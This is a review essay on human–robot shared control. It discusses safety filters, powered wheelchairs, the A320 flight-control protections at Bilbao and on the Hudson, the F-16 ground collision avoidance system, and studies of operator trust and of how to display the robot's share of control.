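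The slowdown from the second session to the third is weak evidence for this. The car restarted from a standstill after every accident, and the filters had been preventing accidents, so lap times would have risen without them even if these drivers had learned as much as the others. The comparison between groups in the third session is better evidence because nobody had help. If the small gap there is real, people learned less about driving the car in ten minutes with a filter than in ten minutes of making their own mistakes.

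### An arm in virtual reality

Operators of robot arms may have a safety filter on top of blended control, whereas the racing drivers had only a filter. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* tested both together in a virtual-reality study, in which ten people used a simulated arm to put three coloured cubes in a basket. They made five attempts with each of six set-ups, which combined assistance toward the cubes, on or off, with three ways of handling obstacles: ignoring them, penalising closeness to them, and applying the barrier filter.

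One group of participants preferred the set-up with no assistance or obstacle avoidance, and another preferred assistance combined with the barrier filter. These two set-ups also tended to get the best ratings for control, assistance and safety, but no difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant. Collisions were fewest with the barrier filter alone, which was neither group's favourite.

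The paper suggests that the first group valued transparency and predictability. This is plausible, since an arm that ignores obstacles follows the operator's hand even into a collision. But the questionnaire had no scale for predictability, surprise or trust, although the paper's summary says that people reported more trust. People also had less reason to put up with a filter than they would with a real arm near a person, because hitting a virtual shelf could at worst make the attempt fail.

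### Wheelchair users over several visits

People who drive powered wheelchairs have much more to lose from a collision or a fall off a kerb. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues followed four experienced users over up to five visits to a busy hospital. They drove without help, with the commercial system LUCI, and with LUCI plus a new layer called REACT.

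LUCI slows the chair near obstacles and drop-offs. When LUCI would have to slow the chair a lot, REACT instead searches up to 60 degrees to either side of the user's chosen direction for a safer one and steers toward it. Its scoring puts safety ahead of closeness to the user's direction, so the change of course can be large.

The table gives the number of safety incidents, such as collisions and emergency stops, for the three users who completed all their driving visits. Some users skipped certain tasks, so the counts are best compared across each row.

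| User | Controls | No help | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65, with ALS | Joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aged 64, with a spinal cord injury | Breath-operated switch | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Aged 29, with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing | Joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The youngest user benefited most from help but had the clearest trouble with surprise. He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT. On a scale from 1 to 7, he rated his comfort in controlling the chair 6, 7 and 7 over the three driving visits with REACT, compared with 3, 2 and 2 without help. Yet his ratings of how often he would do such tasks were lowest with REACT. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected changes of heading may have disoriented him because of his impaired vision. On his last visit, he preferred a milder setting and said the smaller changes of direction made the chair easier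 to use.

Someone who can see a wall can usually work out why the chair turned away from it, but someone who can't may know only that the chair has turned. A tablet on the chair showed the direction REACT was steering in, but a screen is of limited use to a person with poor eyesight. Slowing the chair seems to have been the better override for this user, because it was probably less confusing and he had fewer incidents with LUCI alone.

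The user with the breath-operated switch had a third as many incidents with REACT as with LUCI alone, but he rated his own performance slightly higher with LUCI alone.

Surprise may fade with use. The two older users rated their comfort with both kinds of help at 6 on the first driving visit and 7 on the next two. The two who gained most from the help said they had come to understand it better and were changing how they drove to take advantage of it. But they were also getting used to an unfamiliar chair, so their comfort might have risen anyway.

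On the final visit, when users could choose their own tasks, two drove on a van ramp that their caregivers normally handle. Both said they were confident enough to do so only with the assistance on. An occasional unexpected turn seems acceptable given that added confidence, especially as users could switch REACT off with a button.

### Bilbao, 2001

Surprise is more dangerous when the person has only seconds to respond. In an Airbus A320, no mechanical link connects the pilots' sidesticks to the wings or tail. Computers read the sticks and move the control surfaces. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing stalls and loses lift when this angle gets too large. This limits how far pilots can raise the nose in the flare, when they slow the descent just before landing.

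On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board approached Bilbao at night through strong gusts. Shortly before touchdown, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, but the aircraft did not flare. It hit the runway slightly nose down while descending at 6 metres per second, and its nose gear collapsed. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, apparently all during the evacuation. The aircraft was beyond economical repair.

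CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the official Spanish investigation, traced the failure to the angle-of-attack protection. The software did not wait for the angle to become dangerous. It calculated where the angle was heading:

anticipated angle = actual angle + f × rate of change

The factor f depended on how far the pilots pulled the stick back. It was 0 below 5 degrees and rose to 1 at 10 degrees. With the flaps fully extended, the protection switched on when the anticipated angle passed 12 degrees.

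The actual angle was about 10 degrees, and in the critical second it was rising by an average of 3 or 4 degrees per second. With f at 1, the anticipated angle was therefore 13 or 14 degrees, enough to trigger the protection, whereas with f at 0 it would have been 10 degrees, too low to trigger it. The pilots were pulling hard to raise the nose, and this helped to activate the software that kept it down. The actual angle never went above 10 degrees, well below the 15-degree maximum.

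The two pilots also shared control with each other. The computers added their stick movements, and neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Suppose each pulled back by 6 degrees. Either pull alone would have made f only 0.2, for an anticipated angle of less than 11 degrees, but the 12-degree sum would have made f equal to 1. The CIAIAC judged that the protection would probably not have triggered if only one of them had pulled.

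The protection was also latched, so it would stay on until the pilots pushed the stick forward, for example by half a degree for more than half a second. With the runway approaching fast, they naturally kept pulling back. A tailwind gust then reduced the airspeed, which may have led the software to lower the nose further. The software lowers the nose when airspeed drops to damp a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed.

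The crew had met a 55-knot wind and strong turbulence earlier in the descent, but a minute before landing the tower reported a wind of only 8 knots. In the last seconds, automatic voices announced "sink rate" and "dual input", meaning that the plane was descending too fast and that both pilots were steering. Neither warning indicated that software was limiting their command. The captain selected full thrust to abort the landing at less than 50 feet, too late for the engines to respond. Better training on the protection could hardly have prepared the pilots for this, because the protection's designers had not considered this combination of gusts and simultaneous commands.

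The override had no benefit on this flight to offset the surprise, because the aircraft was not about to stall. Over many flights the protection has more benefit to weigh against such surprises, since a stall near the ground can kill everyone on board. The designers had added the anticipation so that the protection would act sooner in violent manoeuvres and have more time to prevent a stall, but it also made the software respond to a gust as if a stall were starting. When Airbus simulated the landing with older software that lacked this feature, the failure did not occur.

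Airbus kept the protection but changed when it activates. In March 2001, the company issued temporary procedures for gusty approaches. Crews had to use less flap, which raised the protection's activation threshold from 12 to 14.5 degrees, and fly faster. They also had to abort the landing immediately if the sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet.

New software then removed the anticipation term. Below 200 feet, it also let pilots cancel the protection by easing their pull on the stick, without pushing the nose down, if the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees below the threshold. FlightGlobal described this as the second modification of the protection, which the accident had shown to be oversensitive. The authorities required the new software on the whole A320 family by the end of 2002. The CIAIAC also recommended that Iberia train its crews not to use both sticks at once unless one pilot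 presses the button that cancels the other's input.

### The Hudson River, 2009

The same protection limited a pilot's command again on 15 January 2009, this time when the aircraft really was slow. US Airways flight 1549, also an A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries.

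According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the Airbus A320 was in its angle-of-attack protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. The computers raised the nose less than the captain commanded when he pulled back for the flare. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the protection as having "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack at touchdown was 13 to 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum. Damping of speed oscillations had offset part of the captain's pull.

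This override helped by letting the captain pull the stick all the way back without stalling just above the river. For most of the descent, the aircraft had flown at or slightly below the lowest speed the system normally lets pilots select, and it had no engine power to recover with. A few more degrees of nose-up might have softened the impact, but nobody can say by how much. The NTSB lists the weakened response as only one of several reasons a crew would probably miss the recommended conditions for landing on water. In simulator tests, pilots who knew the engines were going to fail met those conditions in one attempt out of 12.

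A black and amber strip beside the airspeed scale showed that the protection was on. The NTSB considers this sufficient in normal flight but easy to overlook in an emergency, and it concluded that the captain's narrowed attention made it hard for him to keep track of the low speed. The A320 also has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it. Fifteen of those alerts sounded between 300 feet and the water, so they probably suppressed the low-speed warning, which the system also blocks below 100 feet. The stick gave the captain no signal he could feel.

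Even a pilot who saw the strip might not have known what it meant for the flare. The protection can weaken a nose-up command while the wing is still several degrees from its limit, but a pilot could reasonably assume that it only prevents a stall and so doesn't alter commands until the wing is close to that limit. The captain may not have been surprised by the weakened response, because a slow aircraft without engine power would respond sluggishly anyway.

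The NTSB concluded that training on this point would help pilots understand how the aircraft responds in protection mode. It recommended that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach it in ground school (recommendation A-10-74).

Training is a better remedy for the problem on the Hudson than it would have been for the one at Bilbao. A pilot who knows that flying slowly can weaken the flare has a reason to keep more speed during the descent, while there is still time. At Bilbao, the crew had about five seconds between the last strong gusts and the runway, and they could regain full control only by pushing the nose toward the ground. Even a pilot who knew the rule could not reasonably be expected to do that, so the software had to change.

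## What makes operators trust a robot that shares control?

After an override, an operator has to decide whether to depend on the same software next time, and that decision rests partly on trust. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

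Trust is an attitude, and experimenters usually measure it with a rating, such as how strongly people agree that a robot was trustworthy. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether people leave the automation on, take over from it, or stop watching it. Someone in a hurry may rely on a robot they distrust, and someone who trusts a robot may still steer by hand because they enjoy it.

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. Neither a rating nor a record of use shows whether trust is calibrated. Suppose a robot predicts the correct cup nine times out of ten on a tidy table and five times out of ten on a cluttered one. An operator with calibrated trust watches it more closely when the table is cluttered. An operator who would rate it 4 out of 5 on both tables trusts it too much on the cluttered table or too little on the tidy one.

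### Why shared control hides the evidence

To judge how much to trust the robot, operators need to know which results depended on its help. Suppose an operator makes 20 reaches with a robot arm under blended control, and 18 succeed. The operator might have managed all 18 alone, or might have managed only 10 and needed the robot's help for the other eight. The record is the same in both cases, so the operator can tell them apart only by trying some reaches without help.

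Operators who credit themselves with the robot's successes will trust it too little, but also blaming themselves for its mistakes raises their trust. If a robot spoils one reach in five and the operator puts half of those mistakes down to their own poor aim, it will seem to spoil only one in ten. These errors can partly cancel, so an operator may trust the robot about the right amount overall and still not know when to be careful.

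Earlier experiments give some support for both errors. The students in Wen's experiment felt more in control when software silently discarded their mistakes, and the people whom Javdani and colleagues studied did not blame the shared-control methods for misaligned forks that the algorithm had caused. But people don't always take the credit. In the gripper study by Davis and colleagues, participants who noticed the help believed it had improved their performance even when it came too late to matter. None of these experiments tested whether the mistaken credit or blame affected trust.

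The problem is much smaller when each machine acts separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which pilots dealt with several drones, one of them unreliable. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said the team found no evidence that bad experiences with one technology spoiled the pilots' view of similar ones. A pilot can see which drone went wrong, but the operator of a blended arm sees only the combined motion.

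Reliance is also hard to observe in blended control, because the operator often has no switch for turning the robot's help on or off. A light touch on the stick could mean that the operator trusts the robot, or that their hand is tired.

### Ratings rise with agreement and good results

A robot may have a better way to do a task than the operator. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a robot could steer people toward the better way without losing their trust. They asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table with a robot arm and a joystick. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the robot's preferred target. The joystick input only indicated what the person wanted, and the software chose every movement.

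One version of the robot followed the person's preference, and another always went for its own target. A third estimated how willing the person was to change their mind, and insisted only if it predicted that they would. It scored the better bottle at 11 points and the other at 10, and subtracted 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement with the person. Three such steps removed 0.96 points, almost all of the better bottle's one-point advantage, and a fourth made insisting score lower than giving way. The scoring therefore rewarded giving way early to stubborn people.

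Everyone did the task three times and then rated two statements about trust from 1 to 5. With the robot that insisted selectively, 12 of 16 people went along with its choice at least once, compared with two of 17 who changed bottles when the robot followed their preference. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Trust in the selectively insistent robot averaged 3.94, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored its operator. The robot that always followed people's preference scored highest on average, but not significantly higher than the selective one.

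Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the selective robot improved performance while keeping people's trust. However, the performance gain follows from how they assigned points. Nothing in the task as they describe it made one bottle visibly better, so participants could judge whether the robot respected their wishes but not whether it was right to insist. The researchers also describe warning the other two groups, but not the group with the stubborn robot, that the robot had "a mind of its own", so some of that group's distrust may have been surprise.

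Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, used a true blend and a task with a clear standard of success. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 32 steered a robot arm in the next room along a curve shown on a screen while tapping a memorised rhythm on a keyboard. After training, each person did five ten-second trials with the robot's weight in the blend at 0 or 0.2, and five with it at 0.6 or 0.8. The researchers told participants that the weight might change, but not what it was.

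People noticed the difference and rated the robot as more autonomous at the high weights. They also trusted it more, even though they had less control, and rated the work as less demanding. Two objective measures of mental load, tapping errors and changes in pupil size, showed no clear difference. Answers to a single question about trust correlated strongly with scores on an eight-item scale of how reliable and capable the robot was (r = 0.87). Using the single question would make it easier to ask operators about trust more often.

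The robot's command in this study was always the correct point on the curve. Giving it a weight of 0.8 removed four fifths of the error in the person's command, and increasing that weight always improved tracking. People gave lower trust ratings when tracking was worse (r = −0.56), but the weight affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that they were judging the robot by its accuracy. At a weight of 0, they were rating the reliability of a controller that contributed nothing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been more comfortable with better performance.

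Pan and colleagues also tested whether the link between load and trust depended on the robot's weight. At high weights, people who found the task more demanding seemed to trust the robot less, while at low weights trust stayed about the same whatever the load. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the robot's weight may affect load and trust independently, but 24 people are too few to rule out a modest connection.

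### Using a robot that makes mistakes

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) deliberately made the robot fail. Thirteen people, most of them experienced video game players, used a remote arm to sort three coloured objects into boxes. In what Lin and colleagues call shared control, the person moved the arm near an object and pressed a button to have the robot grasp or place it. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole job, and the person approved its actions and corrected mistakes. Both modes are closer to switched control than to blended control. Text on the screen showed when the robot was acting.

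When the robot made no mistakes, the job took an average of 116 seconds by hand, 83 with shared control and 44 with supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. Participants looked at the relevant parts of the screen 71 percent of the time when they steered by hand, but only 48 percent under supervisory control.

Lin and colleagues then introduced one, two or three errors into the six actions of each trial. In some trials the robot chose the wrong object or box, and in others it missed a grasp or put an object down in slightly the wrong place. Twelve people still preferred supervisory control if errors were occasional. If errors were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred to work by hand. Most people kept using the robot for at least five of the six actions and stepped in only to correct it, though some gave up on it and did nearly everything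 themselves.

The researchers assumed that fewer interventions meant more trust, and did not ask participants to rate their trust. But people can have good reasons to use a robot they expect to fail. Each action took about 19 seconds on average by hand and about 7 under supervisory control. If a person redoes every failed action by hand, letting the robot try first takes an average of 7 + 19p seconds per action, where p is the robot's error rate. This is faster than doing every action by hand as long as p is below about 0.6, and the robot in this study never failed at more than half of the actions.

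Twelve of the 13 participants were more willing to use the robot when its errors were missed grasps, which take less effort to correct than a wrong choice of object. One said they would use supervisory control to save effort "unless the success rate is very low". Making errors easier to correct could therefore lead operators to rely on the robot more, even if their opinion of it doesn't change.

Chiou and colleagues collected ratings and a record of use. Twenty people drove a simulated rescue robot to a victim and back, either steering by joypad or letting the robot drive itself to a point on the map. Ten could switch between these modes only themselves, while the other ten used a system whose software could also switch if the robot was making poor progress. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced every switch. On each run, sensor noise disrupted the robot's driving for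 30 seconds, and a 30-second puzzle distracted the person at another time.

Average trust over five runs was 4.71 out of 5 when the software could also switch modes and 4.39 when only the person could, but the difference was not significant. When the software could switch modes, trust rose significantly, from 4.6 in the first run to 4.9 in the last. In the other group it rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not significant. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people came to know the robot better when it took the initiative. But the gains were 0.3 and 0.2 points, so these data barely distinguish the groups. Also, one of the two statements in the trust score was about whether the robot had contributed to the team's success, and a person can agree with that without trusting the robot.

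People's trust ratings were not linked to how much they used the autonomous mode in either group. Nearly everyone trusted the robot and let it drive for most of the run, so there was little variation to explain. With ten people per group, only a very strong link would have reached statistical significance. But in the group with switching software, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions finished faster and made fewer switches themselves.

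Personality may also affect trust. When only the operator could switch modes, operators who believed more strongly that what happens to them depends on their own actions trusted the robot less. Chiou and colleagues suggest that such people are reluctant to hand over control and so don't learn how well the robot performs. But they found no link between this trait and how much people used the autonomous mode, which is evidence against their explanation.

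Operators' reliance on a robot can also lag behind a change in its reliability. In an earlier experiment by Desai and colleagues, which Chiou and colleagues summarise, operators could choose between robot-assisted and fully autonomous driving. When reliability dropped and then recovered, they took longer to return to full autonomy than they had taken to leave it.

### An override that pilots came to accept

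The strongest evidence on trust in overrides comes from fighter pilots. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered the US fleet in September 2014 after decades of development, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Pilots had fiercely resisted it, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators.

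The designers gave the collision avoidance system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way. If they left it on for only half of their flights, a system able to prevent 98 percent of crashes would prevent about 49 percent.

Needless interventions were the main threat to acceptance because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing on one flight in 100,000, and the system pulls up without cause on one in 10,000. Pilots would get ten false pull-ups for every rescue. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers set the 1.5-second limit on early recoveries to follow the second rule.

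Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, which they had seen in flight tests, and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. They could anticipate a recovery because two arrows on the head-up display move together as it approaches.

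Pilots also keep considerable authority. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that the pilot be able to interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, and choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. They say the off switch increased pilots' trust.

The system's successes are easy to recognise. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Because the pilot was unconscious, the recovery was clearly the system's work. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves. By contrast, a filter that slightly slows every approach to a shelf may prevent many more collisions without producing an event that an operator could count.

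Pilots can also trust such a system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them every time will fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could make this easier by showing how close the aircraft is to the limit. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and likewise found that the arrows could change how pilots fly.

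Overall, Ho and colleagues judged that the pilots trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. The pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software whether or not the software was at fault. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) likewise concluded from a case study that the way engineers designed and tested the system encouraged calibrated trust, and they attributed the system's success partly to the close fit between the cultures of engineers and test pilots.

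These judgments come from interviews, though, not from comparing each pilot's expectations with the system's error rate. The test pilots had also seen the system in action much more than an ordinary pilot would. And because they experienced the low rate of false alarms, the familiar manoeuvre, the arrows and the off switch together, nobody can say how much each contributed to their trust.

### Trust in the robot or satisfaction with the result?

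An operator can be satisfied with the attempt that has just ended and still not trust what the robot will do next, perhaps in worse conditions. Someone can be pleased with how an arm moved an empty cup and still refuse to let it carry hot soup. A rating given right after a few easy successes can't distinguish trust from satisfaction.

Most of the laboratory ratings came from short sessions. Participants in the bottle study did three trials, and Pan's whole session took about 50 minutes. The robots in both studies made few or no visible mistakes, so people had little chance to lose trust, let alone regain it. Chiou and colleagues used a robot that sometimes drove badly, but only for the same 30 seconds in each run, and trust was near the top of the scale from the start. Lin's robot failed often enough to test trust properly, but the researchers measured only use and preference.

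Pan's result is therefore best read as satisfaction with accurate tracking. The bottle study mostly concerns operators' satisfaction with how the robot responded to their input. Its collaboration ratings included a statement about satisfaction and followed the same pattern as its trust ratings. The racing drivers' trust ratings are hard to interpret too, because one group rated an imaginary assistant.

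Lin's findings are about reliance, which they suggest depends heavily on how hard it is to fix a mistake. Chiou's findings come closer to trust in the robot, because people rated it repeatedly after seeing it struggle, but the evidence that trust grew is thin. The fighter pilots' accounts concern trust most directly. The pilots were deciding whether to leave on a system that could take control of the aircraft close to the ground, and their reasons went beyond how the last flight had felt.

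All the evidence from people who saw a machine fail, or had to plan for its failure, comes from systems that take over visibly. Operators have the most trouble telling whether a mistake was theirs or the robot's under blended control. None of these studies compared operators' trust in a robot that blends control with its actual reliability.

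## Should the operator be shown how much the robot is doing?

Operators have trouble telling the robot's mistakes from their own under blended control. Making the robot's share easier to notice is an obvious remedy, but it requires attention or effort, and designers disagree about whether it is worth it. They can leave the help unannounced, let the operator feel it, show it on a display, or stop mixing the commands and let one party steer at a time. Some machines combine these approaches.

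### Leaving help unannounced

An operator reaching for a cup needs to watch the cup, and any report on the robot's share of the control is one more thing to watch. Silent help can also leave people's sense of control intact. At longer delays, the students in Wen's first experiment felt more in control when software discarded up to half of their commands. Silent help need not deceive operators either, because a manual can explain it.

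The case for not showing the operator the robot's share is strongest when the software doesn't have to predict what the person wants. A tremor filter, for example, removes the shaking from a surgeon's hand movements wherever the hand is going. But when software pulls an arm toward the cup it predicts the operator wants, the operator has to notice and correct wrong predictions, which is harder if the software doesn't show what it is doing.

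In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues had 25 people use a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort rubbish into recycling bins. Each person tried direct control, blended control without feedback, and the same blended control with four kinds of feedback about the predicted goal. The prediction and blending software stayed the same throughout.

With every kind of feedback, the software predicted the operator's goal correctly for more of the time than with silent help, and it changed its prediction less often. Since the software was identical, the improvement must have come from how people steered. Those who could see or hear a wrong prediction could push in a direction that made their goal clearer. Only two people liked silent help best for shelving, and only one did for sorting.

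So not showing operators what the robot is doing can reduce performance when the robot's help depends on a predicted goal. It may make no difference for small corrections that don't depend on one, but the study did not test those.

### Feeling disagreement through the stick

Haptic shared control, which Abbink and colleagues have long advocated for driving, uses motors to push the stick or wheel toward the position the software has calculated. In the simplest design, the machine follows the position of the stick, so forces at the operator's hand resolve any difference between the operator's input and the software's before a command reaches the machine's own motors.

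A simple model treats both the software and the operator's arm as springs. If the software pulls the stick toward position xᵣ with stiffness kᵣ, and the operator pulls it toward xₕ with stiffness kₕ, the stick comes to rest at

x = (kₕxₕ + kᵣxᵣ) / (kₕ + kᵣ)

This has the same form as a blend in which the robot's weight is kᵣ / (kₕ + kᵣ), but here the operator can change the weight by tensing or relaxing. Suppose the software's spring has a stiffness of 1 newton per centimetre. If the operator's arm has a stiffness of 3, the robot's weight is 0.25. If the arm relaxes to a stiffness of 1, the weight rises to 0.5, and if the operator lets go, it rises to 1. An operator who disagrees can take back most of the control by stiffening their grip, without having to find a button. In an ordinary blend where the robot's weight is fixed at 0.75, the operator's weight stays at 0.25 however hard they try.

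Resisting the stick takes effort, though. If the software pulls it toward a point 4 centimetres left of centre, an operator who wants to keep it centred has to push back with 4 newtons, a little more than the weight of a full drink can, for as long as the pull lasts. A stiffer spring makes the pull easier to feel but more tiring to resist. When the software has predicted the wrong goal, the operator has to resist the stick while steering. People in the experiment by Endo and colleagues felt less in control when a handle pushed them toward the wrong target.

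The force also shows only disagreement. When the operator holds the stick where the software would put it, the spring exerts no force, just as the disagreement angle is zero when their commands agree. But the operator can quickly check where the software would move the stick by letting go of it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, argue that existing haptic guidance mostly conveys physical constraints, such as obstacles, and often makes people comply passively instead of showing them what goal the robot has inferred. They also cite Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), who reported that haptic feedback improved human-robot agreement and user satisfaction in shared autonomy.

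### Making the arm easier or harder to move

An ordinary joystick has no motors to push the hand, so Chen and colleagues applied the forces to the robot arm instead. The arm responds more readily when the operator steers in the direction of the robot's command and more sluggishly otherwise. Even with a game controller, the operator can see from the arm's motion when their steering differs from the robot's command.

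When the software has low confidence in its predicted goal, it adds drag. The strength of the drag is

d = d₁ − d₂ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the operator's push and the robot's direction. The constant d₁ is 2, and d₂ depends on confidence. Halfway to the confidence threshold, d₂ is 1. With the settings in the study, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second then meets an extra 1 newton of drag along the robot's direction, 2 newtons at right angles to it and 3 newtons in the opposite direction.

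Above the threshold, the minus sign becomes a plus, and a spring force that pulls the arm toward the blended target replaces the drag. At full confidence, with the arm 1 centimetre short of that target, the extra pull is about 3.2 newtons if the operator pushes in the same direction as the robot and almost nothing if they push the opposite way.

Operators can't read the confidence directly from these forces. As confidence rises toward the threshold, the drag becomes more uneven. At the threshold, d₂ falls to zero, so the drag is equally strong in every direction. As confidence rises further, the drag becomes more uneven again.

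Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the system to grasp stationery from a desk. In some trials they kept to one item, and in others an audio prompt told them to switch to another, sometimes followed by a return to the first. With the forces, they finished faster than with an ordinary blend, spent less time on fine adjustments near the object, and gave commands that agreed more closely with the robot's. Compared with direct control, the ordinary blend also saved time but did not improve agreement between the commands, and it reduced agreement when people went back and forth between items. Ten of the 12 preferred the version with the forces, and the benefits appeared with both a game controller and a haptic device.

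Chen and colleagues conclude that communicating the robot's intent made the difference. That may be right, but above the threshold the force also helps by pulling the arm toward the target. A blend with an equally strong pull that did not vary with direction would have been a closer comparison.

The forces also give the operator little information about why the arm resists. Chen and colleagues use them to steer people toward the predicted goal and away from postures in which the arm can barely move in some direction. When both apply, the software merges them into one force. In the version they illustrate, it takes the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, so strengths of 3 and 1 combine to about 3.01, whichever cause is stronger. An operator who feels the arm drag can't tell whether to insist on a different goal or choose a different approach.

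### Showing the goal and the path

A display can be more specific about the robot's intention. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) distinguishes legible help, where people can tell what the goal is, from predictable help, where the robot moves as they expect. Help can be legible without being predictable. For example, a robot heading for the right object may first move away from it to avoid a joint limit, and an operator who knows only the goal may take this for a mistake.

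Twenty-seven people wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the wearer's view, and used a game controller to grasp four objects with a Fetch robot. One group saw no information about the robot's help. Another saw a sphere around the object the software had inferred was the target. The third saw the sphere and ghostly grippers marking the robot's planned path. Everyone used direct control first, then tried three blends in random order, with the robot's input weighted at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

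| Display | Share of the movement with no operator input | Predictability (1–5) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path left the controls alone for significantly more of the movement than those who saw neither, and found the robot significantly more predictable. Seeing the goal alone made no detectable difference to either. The usability ratings rose too, but not significantly. With about nine people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

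Brooks and Szafir did not test the path without the sphere. The ghostly grippers already show the goal by leading to the object, so the sphere may be unnecessary.

These results seem to conflict with those of Belsare and colleagues, where a box around the predicted object was enough to help, but the two studies measured different things. An operator needs to know only what the prediction is to correct it, but also needs some idea of what the arm will do next to let go of the stick.

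Letting go of the controls isn't always wise. Brooks and Szafir treat hands-off time as acceptance of the robot's help, and in their study the robot followed grasps that experts had demonstrated, so accepting it was usually reasonable. But a convincing path toward the right object could also persuade operators to let go when the robot is about to knock over a glass its sensors missed.

### Pictures, numbers and speech

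Belsare and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback: a simple and a detailed picture, and a simple and a detailed spoken version. The simple picture, shown on a tablet, had a single box around the most likely object. The detailed picture had a box around every candidate, with a name, a confidence score and a colour from red to green. In the simple spoken version, a voice named the predicted object whenever the prediction changed. In the detailed spoken version, the voice gave the confidence for every candidate above 40 percent.

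None of the pictures did detectably better than the others at aligning the software's prediction with the person's goal. People's preferences differed much more. In the shelving task, 52 percent liked the detailed picture best and 24 percent the simple one. In the sorting task, which had more objects on the table, 16 percent liked the detailed picture best and 48 percent the simple one. One participant who had liked the confidence scores while shelving said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers".

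A voice in the headphones is harder to ignore than a number on a screen. Nobody liked the detailed speech best for shelving, and only two people did for sorting. One participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Speech is also slow, so if the prediction changes twice in three seconds, a sentence about the first change is out of date before it ends. A few people preferred hearing a single word because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

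Feedback had less effect on trust than on steering. Compared with silent help, only the simple picture raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task, where the average went from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Belsare and colleagues see this as a sign that trust depends on matching the display to the task. But the evidence that the two tasks differ is thin, because the same picture went with a nearly equal rise in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, though this was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

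### The weight, the override and the reason

All these displays show what the robot is trying to do rather than how much of the motion it controls. In the system that Belsare and colleagues used, the robot's weight rises with its confidence, so the scores in the detailed picture roughly indicated that weight. Brooks and Szafir used three very different weights and displayed none of them. BRACE displayed its current level of help, but every user saw this display, so the display's effect is unknown.

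A percentage may not be the best way to show how much weight the robot's commands carry. Operators need to know how much the arm will respond if they push, and few people can work that out from "80 percent" while steering. A display could instead draw the range of directions the arm would take if the operator pushed fully to either side. That range would visibly shrink as the robot's weight rose, even while the operator's and robot's commands matched.

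A safety filter's display can show the size of a correction, as the arrows in the racing study did, or the reason for it, as the headset panel for the switch-operating humanoid did. The reason is more useful to the operator in deciding what to do next.

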